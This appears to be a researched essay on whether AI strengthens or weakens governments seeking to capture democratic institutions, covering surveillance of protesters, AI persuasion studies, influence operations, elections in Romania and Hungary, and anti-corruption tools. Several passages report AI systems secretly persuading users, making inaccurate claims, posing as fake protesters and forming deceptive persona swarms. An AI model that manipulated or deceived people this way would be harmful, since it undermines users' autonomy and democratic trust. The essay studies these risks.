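*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, comes closest to a replication. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their positions with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone didn't reliably change a city's total number of protests, but they reduced protests within about 200 metres of them and may have pushed some a block further away.

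These results fit those of Beraja and colleagues well, although the comparison between cities is correlational and gives weaker evidence of cause than the weather method. The paper concludes that face recognition works mainly by letting the police reach organisers early. That interpretation is reasonable, but the paper's data cover protests, cameras and purchases, not what happened to the organisers.

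People still do much of the work of preventing unrest. China's neighbourhood agents visit residents, settle complaints and warn those who seem likely to cause trouble. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that having more agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but having more cameras did not. Many neighbourhoods score agents out of ten each month and deduct two to five points if they fail to prevent collective action.

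Governments now monitor these agents too. The sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 procurement contracts to study cities that track them by GPS and require them to upload live photos from patrols. Protests fell significantly in those cities, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Monitoring officials and monitoring citizens can therefore reinforce each other. A leader who can't trust local police to break up a movement may gain more from tracking the police than from buying more cameras.

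The fear that surveillance creates may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance makes people more compliant at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk.

### What carries over to a country with courts and elections

Face recognition software can identify a protest organiser as quickly in a democracy as in China. Chinese police can then detain her the day before the protest without having to satisfy an independent judge, whereas police in a democracy need a lawful reason to hold her, and a judge may release her the next morning. The software is therefore less useful for stopping protests while the courts still work. It becomes more useful as they weaken, and courts tend to be among the first checks that leaders attack.

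The secret ballot also limits the effect of fear, but an opposition needs people who will publicly collect signatures, watch polling stations and film the police.

Budapest Pride in 2025 was a fairly direct test of whether surveillance deters protest. The Hungarian government had banned the march and authorised face recognition at such events, so anyone who attended risked a fine. The march went ahead on 28 June with the support of the city's opposition mayor. Organisers put the crowd at up to 200,000, far more than in any earlier year, and the police later said they would not fine participants. The ban had received so much publicity that everyone could expect a big crowd, which solved the marchers' coordination problem. A threat of prison might have kept more people away.

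The Chinese data also end before language models could read private messages on a large scale or run convincing fake accounts, so the data may understate what a government could do now.

### Surveillance of protesters and observers in the United States

Around June 2025, the Department of Homeland Security gave immigration agents Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks faces and fingerprints against government databases. Agents had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation.

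Agents have used databases of more than 1.2 billion face images to look up American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants (Bloomberg News, *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database*, 2026). According to the Illinois complaint, people can't decline a scan, and DHS keeps the images for 15 years even if it makes no arrest (Biometric Update, *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*).

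ICE's facial recognition app can't reliably verify who someone is, according to WIRED reporting collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The app was approved only after DHS had dismantled its central privacy reviews and dropped department-wide limits on face recognition. Privacy advocates claim that DHS took its 2023 face recognition policy off its website during Trump's first month back in office (Government Executive, 2026). If so, the app was built within a few months of the policy's removal.

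The system has kept growing. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that in June 2026 ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app that checks immigration status. Anderson (2026) found in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local forces already had such an app. By October ICE was using 12 AI applications and linking its divisions' records through a common data layer, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). Spreading a tool among many agencies makes it harder to control, because a court order against ICE might not bind a county sheriff. Sania and colleagues also found that fragmented systems blur who is responsible for them.

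Agencies can also buy data that connects a person's accounts. Ball (2026) explains in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that someone who once used an anonymous social media account to log in to a delivery service may have linked that account to their home address.

Some of this surveillance covers people who watch and film immigration agents. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* cites a February 2026 Reuters report that two ICE officials had confirmed an internal system with names, photographs, number plates and descriptions of suspicious conduct. Hagens Berman, a law firm suing DHS, quotes an instruction to gather details on "agitators, protestors, etc., so we can capture it all in one consolidated form." The firm says agents have used the full names of observers who had never identified themselves. One observer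 in Minnesota lost her membership of Global Entry, a fast-track border programme, three days after an encounter with an agent, and no judge has to approve such a penalty in advance.

The most detailed account comes from Maine, where four observers are suing. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), their lawyers say that an agent phoned one observer to warn that she could be put on a domestic terrorism watchlist. He also entered her in an investigative database, and border officers later detained her and her spouse. Both have stopped observing. The other two have cut back or now take precautions. Agents also led observers to their own homes, showing them that the government knew where they lived.

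This is good evidence of deterrence but weaker evidence about AI. An agent can look up a car's owner from its number plate and telephone her without any AI, though face recognition can also identify someone on foot. Four people who went to court also aren't a representative sample, because bolder observers may have carried on without suing and more frightened ones may not have dared to.

National protests did not shrink either. Organisers estimated that about 5 million people joined the "No Kings" demonstrations in June 2025 and nearly 7 million in October, after agents had been using the app for months. Someone in a crowd of 100,000 has little reason to expect a phone call, far less than two neighbours filming an arrest. A movement depends on people like those neighbours between its large protests.

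### How the courts have dealt with it

In the Maine case, the government first told the judge that the threats were empty, that they violated policy and that a few officers had made them. The judge denied emergency relief because he couldn't tell whether the threats reflected a policy or individual misconduct. The plaintiffs then obtained records and testimony about agents from two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine. When one team reported that it was leading observers somewhere, the command centre had replied "Take em home." According to Protect Democracy, the department's witness testified that agents were allowed to do this. The plaintiffs asked for an injunction in October 2026, more than eight months after the operation began.

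Other cases have failed or made less progress. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota over force against protesters and observers (O'Neal, 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*). In July the privacy group EPIC and three observers sued over what they call a secret DHS policy of collecting data on people who exercise their right to observe (EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration’s Secret Tracking of People*). They also object to the withdrawal of the face recognition policy and of an older privacy policy for mobile apps (EPIC's *Complaint*, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, DHS may have to change its practice, but an observer who stopped observing in January will already have missed most of the year.

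### What movements did with AI, and what they did without it

AI can do work for which a small opposition group would otherwise need a translator, a coordinator and a lawyer. It can translate a leaflet on legal rights into ten languages in a minute, match volunteer drivers with people who need lifts, draft a complaint for someone whose phone the police have seized, or rewrite an announcement for students and pensioners. In their survey, George and Klaus found real projects of this kind, but most were small or at an early stage. It is hard to find clear cases in which AI decided whether a movement succeeded.

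Nepal had one of the fastest recent uprisings, and ordinary messaging is enough to explain its speed. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered 26 social media platforms blocked. Young people were already angry about corruption and sharing videos of politicians' children living in luxury. They protested on 8 September, and police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban that night, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate who should be interim leader. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office on 12 September.

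Some of Nepal's protesters may well have used AI to write or translate posts, but no step in organising the protests depended on it. The government probably did more to bring people together by blocking 26 platforms at once, which gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day. A government able to pick out a few dozen organisers would not have needed such a crude measure. The protests therefore show how fast people can organise against a state with little capacity for targeted surveillance, but not that they could do the same against a state that has that capacity.

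A jewellery seller in Chicago started a Facebook group in January 2025 for sharing sightings of ICE. It stayed small until a large operation began in September, then grew to nearly 100,000 members, according to FIRE's *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*. An app called Eyes Up put videos of immigration operations on a map after its creator and his moderators approved each one. AI could have helped sort the videos or translate the posts, but the group grew because residents were frightened and already used Facebook.

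In Granovetter's terms, a movement's hardest task at the start is to convince people that others will come, and a well-written leaflet does little to convince them. Labour matters more later, when volunteers have to run a legal fund or a voter registration drive for months. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), Zeynep Tufekci argues that movements which gather quickly online often lack the experience of working together that they need once the government responds. AI could do some of their office work, but it might leave them with even less of that experience.

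### How quickly each side adapts

| Who acted | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police | Bought more face recognition after unrest | About a quarter of a year |
| DHS | Went from launching Mobile Fortify to over 100,000 uses | About seven months |
| US Justice Department | Got an ICE-tracking app off Apple's store | One day |
| Chicago residents | Built a small Facebook group up to nearly 100,000 members | Weeks |
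| Nepali protesters | Went from the platform ban to the prime minister's resignation | Five days |
| Federal court in Illinois | Ordered relief over the removed app and group | About seven months |

Movements usually change tactics faster than governments buy technology, but a government can act within a day if it only has to persuade a company. On 2 October 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said that Apple had removed an app called ICEBlock after the Justice Department asked it to that day. Apple also removed Eyes Up, which it had approved a month earlier, and Facebook soon disabled a Chicago group. Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos* notes that ICEBlock's makers sued in December. The creators of the Chicago group and of Eyes Up sued in February 2026 and won a preliminary injunction on 5 May. None of this required AI. Chicago residents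 also warned one another with whistles, which do not depend on an app store.

Masks are a cheap way for protesters to evade face recognition, but they work less well than they once did. In July 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that masks raised the error rate of the best face recognition programs from about 0.3 percent to about 5 percent, and many other programs did far worse. By the end of that year, newer programs had clearly improved at recognising masked faces. Masks also don't prevent tracking by phone or number plate.

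Organisers can move from public pages to encrypted chats, which keep outsiders from reading messages but not from joining under a false name. Ball describes a hypothetical in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over several months, get into protest groups on Signal and report the time and place of each meeting. He says the technology already exists. The company Massive Blue has sold AI personas to American police for undercover work, including one of a college protester. There is no public evidence that such accounts have broken up a movement. But software could keep up thousands of false identities, far more than the few a human officer can keep up convincingly.

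The obvious defence is to admit only people whom a member has met in person, but this makes a movement grow more slowly. If a group started with 20 people and every member brought in one trusted newcomer each week, it would need about 12 weeks to reach 80,000 members, and few real groups would recruit that steadily. The open Facebook group in Chicago gained slightly more than 80,000 members within weeks.

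A 12-week delay would matter a great deal when parliament is about to replace the judges, though it might not in a campaign for an election two years away. El Salvador's legislature removed its constitutional judges in a single evening. After a removal that fast, a movement that can openly invite everyone might hold a mass protest the next morning, while one that has to vet every newcomer would still be recruiting when the new judges issued their first rulings.

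## Whether AI propaganda keeps voters from removing a government

Most citizens never join a movement, and a leader who can't stop protests may still win the next election comfortably. Propaganda would speed up capture if it won the leader enough seats to rewrite the constitution, or if it made voters accept attacks on courts and newspapers that they would otherwise punish. It could also convince opponents that resistance is useless, so they stay home.

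A little persuasion can be enough to secure a supermajority. In 2014, Fidesz kept two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with less than half of the vote, and under similar rules a shift of one or two points can decide the last few seats needed. Election propaganda also has to work only until the polls close, while getting people to accept a purge of the judges, or to give up hope, requires an effect that lasts through months of bad news.

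### What a conversation with a persuasive AI can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models that was trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues and more than 91,000 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models typically moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. A conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

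Giving the models personal information about each participant made them less than half a point more persuasive, though Forethought imagines a ruling party winning landslides with precisely targeted messages. Telling models to argue from evidence had a larger effect. They were 27 percent more persuasive than models told simply to persuade, and also more persuasive than models that told stories or appealed to the listener's values.

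Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But the researchers also paired a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model that picked the draft reply that looked most convincing. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An opposition party could run a similar system on its own computers.

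In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether an AI model could change voters' preferences in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that their preferences moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. That shift is small, but political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one point. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the effect was nearly three times stronger among about 1,500 Canadians before their 2025 election, and fell by more than half when the model couldn't cite facts and data.

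In Massachusetts, where the model argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. People seem easier to persuade on a question they have barely thought about than on a candidate they have watched for years. If so, AI would be poor at saving a government that voters already know and dislike, but better at defending a technical change to how a judicial council picks its members. The second use may be more dangerous because voters seldom have firm views about judicial councils, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

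AI can now persuade people better than professional persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more. Its advantage came from volume, since it replied with about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. A party with few skilled campaigners has the most to gain from this, and the opposition is more often in that position.

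Changing people's minds is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found that a short AI conversation made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in a second. The versions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Most of the gain in signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Such persuasion could greatly help an opposition with many silent supporters, though signing a petition in Britain carries none of the risk it might carry under a vindictive government.

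### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, but the share fell when the models were set up to be more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to pack in information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

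Lying doesn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. This is only mildly reassuring, because listeners didn't penalise the errors either. In the experiment with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up, so a campaign gains little from being accurate. Lin's team also found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all were told to stay factual.

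### Whether the effect lasts, and whether anyone listens

After a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on policy views remained in the *Science* experiments, and about a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment. In the debater study, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by five to ten months after the conversation, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. A government could ignore this decay if it reached voters in the last week of a campaign, but it would have to keep persuading people if it wanted them to tolerate years of attacks on the courts.

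AI propaganda would also have to get voters to listen. Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid for it, whereas a voter can close the chat. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life by building a chatbot platform that 3,160 registered voters from three American states used for tasks such as planning trips and looking things up. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

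The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by 0.034. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the conversation would produce a swing of 21 percentage points and the eight weeks a swing of 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. Four in ten people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more opportunities.

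The argument's rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people the argument did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Compared with the control group, users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

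A determined government could do more than this experiment did, because the chatbot was instructed to be subtle and nobody had trained the underlying models to persuade. But the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. People rarely bring up politics on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, six weeks before the midterms, when only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

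In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI costs a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving of a quarter to a half may matter more to a government's poorer opponents than to the government itself, which is not short of money if it can spend the state's advertising budget on its own message.

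### What foreign influence campaigns have done with AI

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to two influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operators used an invented identity to run a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently did not know who they worked for and did much of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to fabricate "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

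The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had close to 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did across the campaigns it examined. The company thought the operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, although AI made some of the work easier.

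OpenAI's other findings are similar. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian network that built a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia, but seems to have reached only small audiences. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told LAist in 2024 that AI could produce the content but not solve the main problem, which is distribution, and that still looks right two years later.

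However, foreign operators are a poor model for an elected government. They have to get their stories into newspapers they don't control. A government that controls newspapers can put a faked leak on the front page the same evening, so it may hardly face the obstacle that held back the Russians and Iranians.

### The election that Romania annulled

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-figure support in most polls, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign on TikTok that used thousands of accounts and paid influencers. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Its reasons included undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. Georgescu could not stand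 in the May 2025 rerun, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

The published evidence on Romania's election is mostly about accounts and payments. It doesn't establish how many votes the online campaign changed, or how many of those depended on AI, although people often cite the case as proof that AI can swing an election. Georgescu also held no office, so the case is weak evidence on whether propaganda keeps a government in power. If anything, it suggests that a cheap online campaign can hurt the established parties.

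The annulment matters more for capture than the campaign does. An independent court cancelled the election after apparent manipulation, but a court under a leader's control could give the same reason for cancelling an election that the leader had just lost, and AI-made content will be easy to find in almost any future campaign. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. That standard would at least force a government to show its evidence.

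### Equal tools and unequal audiences

If two parties have equally persuasive AI and reach the same voters, their efforts should roughly cancel out. But if one party reaches more voters, AI would increase its advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI conversation wins over 3 of every 100 voters who have one. If the government reaches 60 percent of the electorate and the opposition only 20 percent, the government gains 1.8 percentage points and loses 0.6, a net gain of 1.2. With older methods that won over 1 voter in 100, the same difference in reach would have given the government a net gain of 0.4 points.

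Governments get that advantage by owning broadcasters, placing state advertising only in friendly outlets, or pressuring platforms. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if campaigns had equal access to AI models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. A leader who can pressure those companies, as the Pentagon tried to pressure Anthropic, would have another way to gain an advantage over opponents.

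Velez and colleagues expect outside auditors and users to restrain a company that secretly tries to persuade its users. Auditors can compare the chatbot's answers over time, and users who notice the persuasion can switch to a rival. A government can remove both restraints. It can keep the auditors out, and if it blocks foreign chatbots and licenses only one domestic supplier, users have no rival to switch to.

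### Hungary's election in April 2026

Hungary is the best test so far of a government with more access to voters than its opponents. By the 2026 campaign, a single pro-government foundation had controlled more than 400 news outlets since 2018, and state advertising had supported friendly media for years. The governing party, Fidesz, also relied heavily on emotional AI-made content in the campaign, according to EDMO's *Hungary’s 2026 election*. It used one AI-generated video of a fictional battlefield execution to warn that a change of government could bring war, according to TVP World's *Hungary’s Fidesz uses AI war video ahead of April 12 vote*. More broadly, Fidesz claimed that the opposition party, Tisza, would give Hungarians' money to Ukraine and drag the country into the fighting. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) notes that the party often supported this claim with misleadingly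 edited videos.

Platforms' restrictions on political advertising removed one way for a rich party to buy reach, so campaigns turned to private Facebook groups. Desmarais (2026) also lists fabricated party platforms and signs of Russian interference. But experts attribute at least 90 percent of the disinformation to domestic sources, mainly Fidesz, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory.

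Fidesz and its ally won 36.3 percent of the domestic list vote and 52 seats. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* reports that Tisza won 55.8 percent and 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to change the constitution. The electoral system that Fidesz had designed to favor itself magnified its defeat. Government-aligned polls also hurt Fidesz by reassuring its leaders when they needed to know they were losing. Autocrats misled by their own repression have the same problem, but Fidesz had it while still facing a real election.

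AI videos and a media empire were therefore not enough to save an unpopular government, but they may still have had some effect. Fidesz might have done worse without them, and similar control of the media, without the AI, had probably helped it win three elections in a row. Tech Policy Press' *Orbán’s Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick*, written by fact-checkers, warns against reading too much into either a win or a loss. Hungary is strong evidence against the claim that AI propaganda makes an incumbent unbeatable, but only weak evidence against the claim that it adds a point or two to the incumbent's vote share.

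The videos may even have hurt Fidesz. In a survey by Political Capital (2026), 90 percent of respondents called AI-made or manipulated videos in politics unacceptable. But people can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it, and the respondents had little confidence that other people could recognise such videos.

### Swarms of artificial personas

Some researchers expect more capable propaganda that would create its own audience. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave in online communities. Its 22 co-authors include David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who also worked on the persuasion experiments.

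In a swarm, AI agents keep fairly stable identities, share information, adjust to the reactions they get, and pursue a common aim with some independence. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with the risk in Africa, distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from sets of invented personas that people direct. For example, forty agents might join a town's Facebook group and chat about football for months. If the government then removed a judge, a few would complain, and others would reply that nobody cares and protest is pointless.

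This makes swarms most relevant to convincing opponents that resistance is useless. A swarm would only have to make them believe that few of their neighbours share their opinion of the government, without changing that opinion, because people who believe they are alone don't resist first. That seems a more plausible route to capture than winning over committed opponents one at a time.

There is little evidence that anyone has done this. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the components already exist, including memory, planning and consistent personas, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. People directed the operations that OpenAI exposed. The lack of known cases is less reassuring than usual because OpenAI can only see its own customers, an operator with an open-weight model has no account that a company could close, and a good swarm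 would look like a group of ordinary people.

A false majority is also vulnerable because people can check it against what they see offline. Fake accounts posing as neighbours can insist that nobody will come to a march, but people can see that this is false once a few thousand have turned up. A swarm of such accounts would do the most damage before the first big crowd gathers, or in places where people seldom meet.

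### Whether distrust of everything helps the government

A common argument is that propaganda can keep a government in power without convincing anyone. If voters conclude that every source lies, they may stop following politics, dismiss a well-documented scandal as another smear, and stay home, while the government's core supporters still vote. AI would add to this distrust by filling the internet with fakes and making real recordings easier to deny.

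Apathy can keep a government in power if it mainly affects opposition voters. Out of 100 voters, suppose 40 support the government and 60 oppose it. If 25 of the 60 give up, the government wins by 40 votes to 35. If cynicism affects both camps equally, the opposition still wins. So the argument holds only if something keeps the government's own voters loyal, such as jobs and contracts that depend on the party, or fear of the other side.

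Turnout in Hungary's election reached a record 79.56 percent (Political Capital, 2026), even though sixteen years of government propaganda and a campaign full of fabrications should have made apathy likely. Any distrust the propaganda created did not keep people at home. One election can't refute the claim that propaganda makes voters apathetic, but anyone who makes that claim has to explain why so many Hungarians voted.

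People can also come to distrust whoever is lying to them. The Americans whose chatbot had secretly tried to persuade them became more suspicious of that chatbot, and many of Georgescu's voters in Romania were rejecting the parties already in power. Incumbents do not seem to have gained much worldwide either. Little and Meng found that ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, but most of their data predate convincing AI fakes.

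The claim is more convincing where voters distrust the government but trust no one else either. Péter Magyar was a former government insider, so Fidesz had trouble presenting him as an ignorant outsider, and he led a single large party that people could vote for. A divided opposition with no such figure would be much more vulnerable, because its voters could easily decide that all politicians are the same. Propagandists could use AI to deepen that cynicism with little effort, for instance by faking a leaked quarrel between two opposition leaders while they are trying to agree on a joint candidate.

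## Whether AI-assisted scrutiny leads to consequences

Voters who think all politicians are the same often have some reason to, because they have seen newspapers expose ministers who then kept their jobs. Odilla and Veloso (2024), in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, warn that exposing corruption without punishing it may make people more tolerant of it. If AI only exposes more scandals, without leading to more punishment, it may do little to slow a leader who is weakening democratic checks.

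### From finding to enforcement

Evidence of wrongdoing has to go through four steps before anyone faces consequences. First, somebody finds it, usually among records that are mostly harmless. Somebody then verifies it, for instance by getting a second document or calling the people it names. Next, a newspaper or campaign group publishes it. The last step is enforcement, in which a prosecutor, a judge, a superior or the electorate acts on it.

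Of the steps in scrutiny, AI speeds up finding problems the most. Resimić's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* lists risky tenders, fake bidders and conflicts of interest among the things AI has helped detect. AI can also find what a keyword search would miss. The New York Times had transcripts from an election-interference group whose members never said outright that they planned to spread misinformation. Reporters used AI to search for passages with a similar meaning, which led to a big story before the 2024 election, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy*.

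AI can compare two registers in seconds, but it speeds up verification less because reporters still have to persuade frightened witnesses to talk. For *China Targets*, an investigation into Beijing's harassment of critics abroad, ICIJ had leaked documents and United Nations procurement data, but it also interviewed targets in 23 countries. AI can fail even at simple data extraction. GIJN describes a newsroom that tried generative AI on politicians' disclosure forms, couldn't get reliable data, and went back to an ordinary open-source program.

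Publishing was already fast, and enforcement is in other people's hands.

### What a million leaked pages would take

Suppose a newsroom receives a million leaked pages. At 50 pages an hour, people would need 20,000 hours to read them. A recent case suggests that this pace is about right. In January 2026 the US Justice Department released about 3 million pages on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two weeks later, about 24 New York Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3 percent of them, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. If each journalist spent ten eight-hour days on the review, they read about 47 pages an hour.

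Suppose a model reads the pages instead and flags 5,000 items, a tenth of which are sound. Checking them at an hour each takes 5,000 hours and yields 500 findings. The table compares this with reading by hand and with a better model. The comparison favors reading by hand, because it assumes that human readers would find the same 500 items without following any false leads.

| | People read everything | Model, a tenth of flags sound | Model, half of flags sound |
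|---|---|---|---|
| Hours people spend reading | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hours people spend checking | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Findings | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Time for a team of ten | About a year | About 3 months | Under 3 weeks |

Machine reading costs far less than human checking. A million pages of 500 words come to about 670 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At Anthropic's list prices from late 2025, one pass would have cost about $670 with its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, or about $3,350 with the much stronger Opus 4.5. Poor scans and long answers would add to that. But 5,000 hours of checking at $40 an hour cost $200,000, so people's time would still be the main expense if the reading cost ten times as much.

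If a prosecutor then takes two years over the findings, the whole process shrinks from about three years to two and a quarter. The better model would save only ten more weeks. None of these figures accounts for what the model misses. A newsroom that never reads the other 995,000 pages won't know whether they included the most important memo.

### What became of the tools that flag spending

Page's hopeful scenario cites Rosie, the software that Operação Serenata de Amor built to check Brazilian politicians' expenses. Rosie was good at finding suspicious claims and had flagged thousands by January 2017, when volunteers spent five days checking them and sent the lower house of Congress 587 requests about 971 reimbursements. The volunteers got 62 answers. The small department in charge was overwhelmed and started sending standard replies that told them to ask the politicians directly.

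They then tried the audit court and the prosecution service, but learned that an official case required a loss of more than 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the procedure. A politician who overclaimed a little every week was therefore unlikely to face one.

One founder responded by having Rosie name politicians on Twitter, and some repaid money. But Twitter's rules on automation stopped Rosie from tagging them, and the public lost interest. By 2021 the founders had left, and donations covered only 62 percent of a monthly budget of under $900. Rosie stopped posting on 10 November 2022 and had not resumed by October 2023. Odilla and Veloso record repayments prompted by Rosie's work, including by a politician who had claimed for 13 meals in one day, but no convictions.

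OPS, an older Brazilian project, achieved more with less automation. Its founder deliberately leaves work for volunteers. To check whether companies hired by politicians were real, volunteers have photographed the companies' addresses. By the group's own count, politicians have repaid 6.22 million reais. Courts sentenced some of them, and one went to jail. OPS had help that Rosie's makers lacked. An official at the audit court advised its founder to file many complaints together, because the court was likely to shelve a single one. The official also introduced him to a journalist, whose popular television programme named 20 politicians.

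Ukraine publishes its state procurement on an open platform, Prozorro, and Transparency International's Dozorro project searches it for rigged tenders. In 2018 Dozorro's developers asked 20 experts whether each of about 3,500 tenders looked risky, hiding the sums and the buyers' names, and trained a model on the answers. They chose this over a fixed list of warning signs because corrupt officials quickly learn to avoid the signs on such a list. In tests, the model helped identify 37 percent more groundless disqualifications of bidders and 298 percent more cases of collusion, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro* (2018).

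Transparency International Ukraine's *Analytics for procurement* counts about 41,000 risky tenders since November 2017 and about 37,000 appeals to regulators and buyers. It lists more than 5,800 tenders as "fixed", or about one in seven of the risky ones. In about 2019, OECD OPSI, which collects examples of public-sector innovation, reported a higher share, with a third of the cases experts reviewed ending in a correction or a penalty.

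Dozorro is still active, and Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO turns 9* says it prevented 1.4 billion hryvnias of wasteful spending in the year to November 2025. In one case, the estimate for a school shelter in Kyiv listed cable clamps at 500 times the market rate. The buyer ignored the team's requests, so the team went to the ombudsman, and the buyer eventually cut the contract by 16 million hryvnias. The review credits specialists and doesn't mention the 2018 model. The figures are the organisation's own, and they measure savings rather than convictions.

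Dozorro probably did better than Rosie because it often catches a bad deal while the buyer can still change it, and because it had official partners. Ukraine's State Audit Service monitored nearly 11,000 procurements in 2025, although 12.4 percent of procurement by value, including defence framework agreements, falls outside its monitoring (Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025*).

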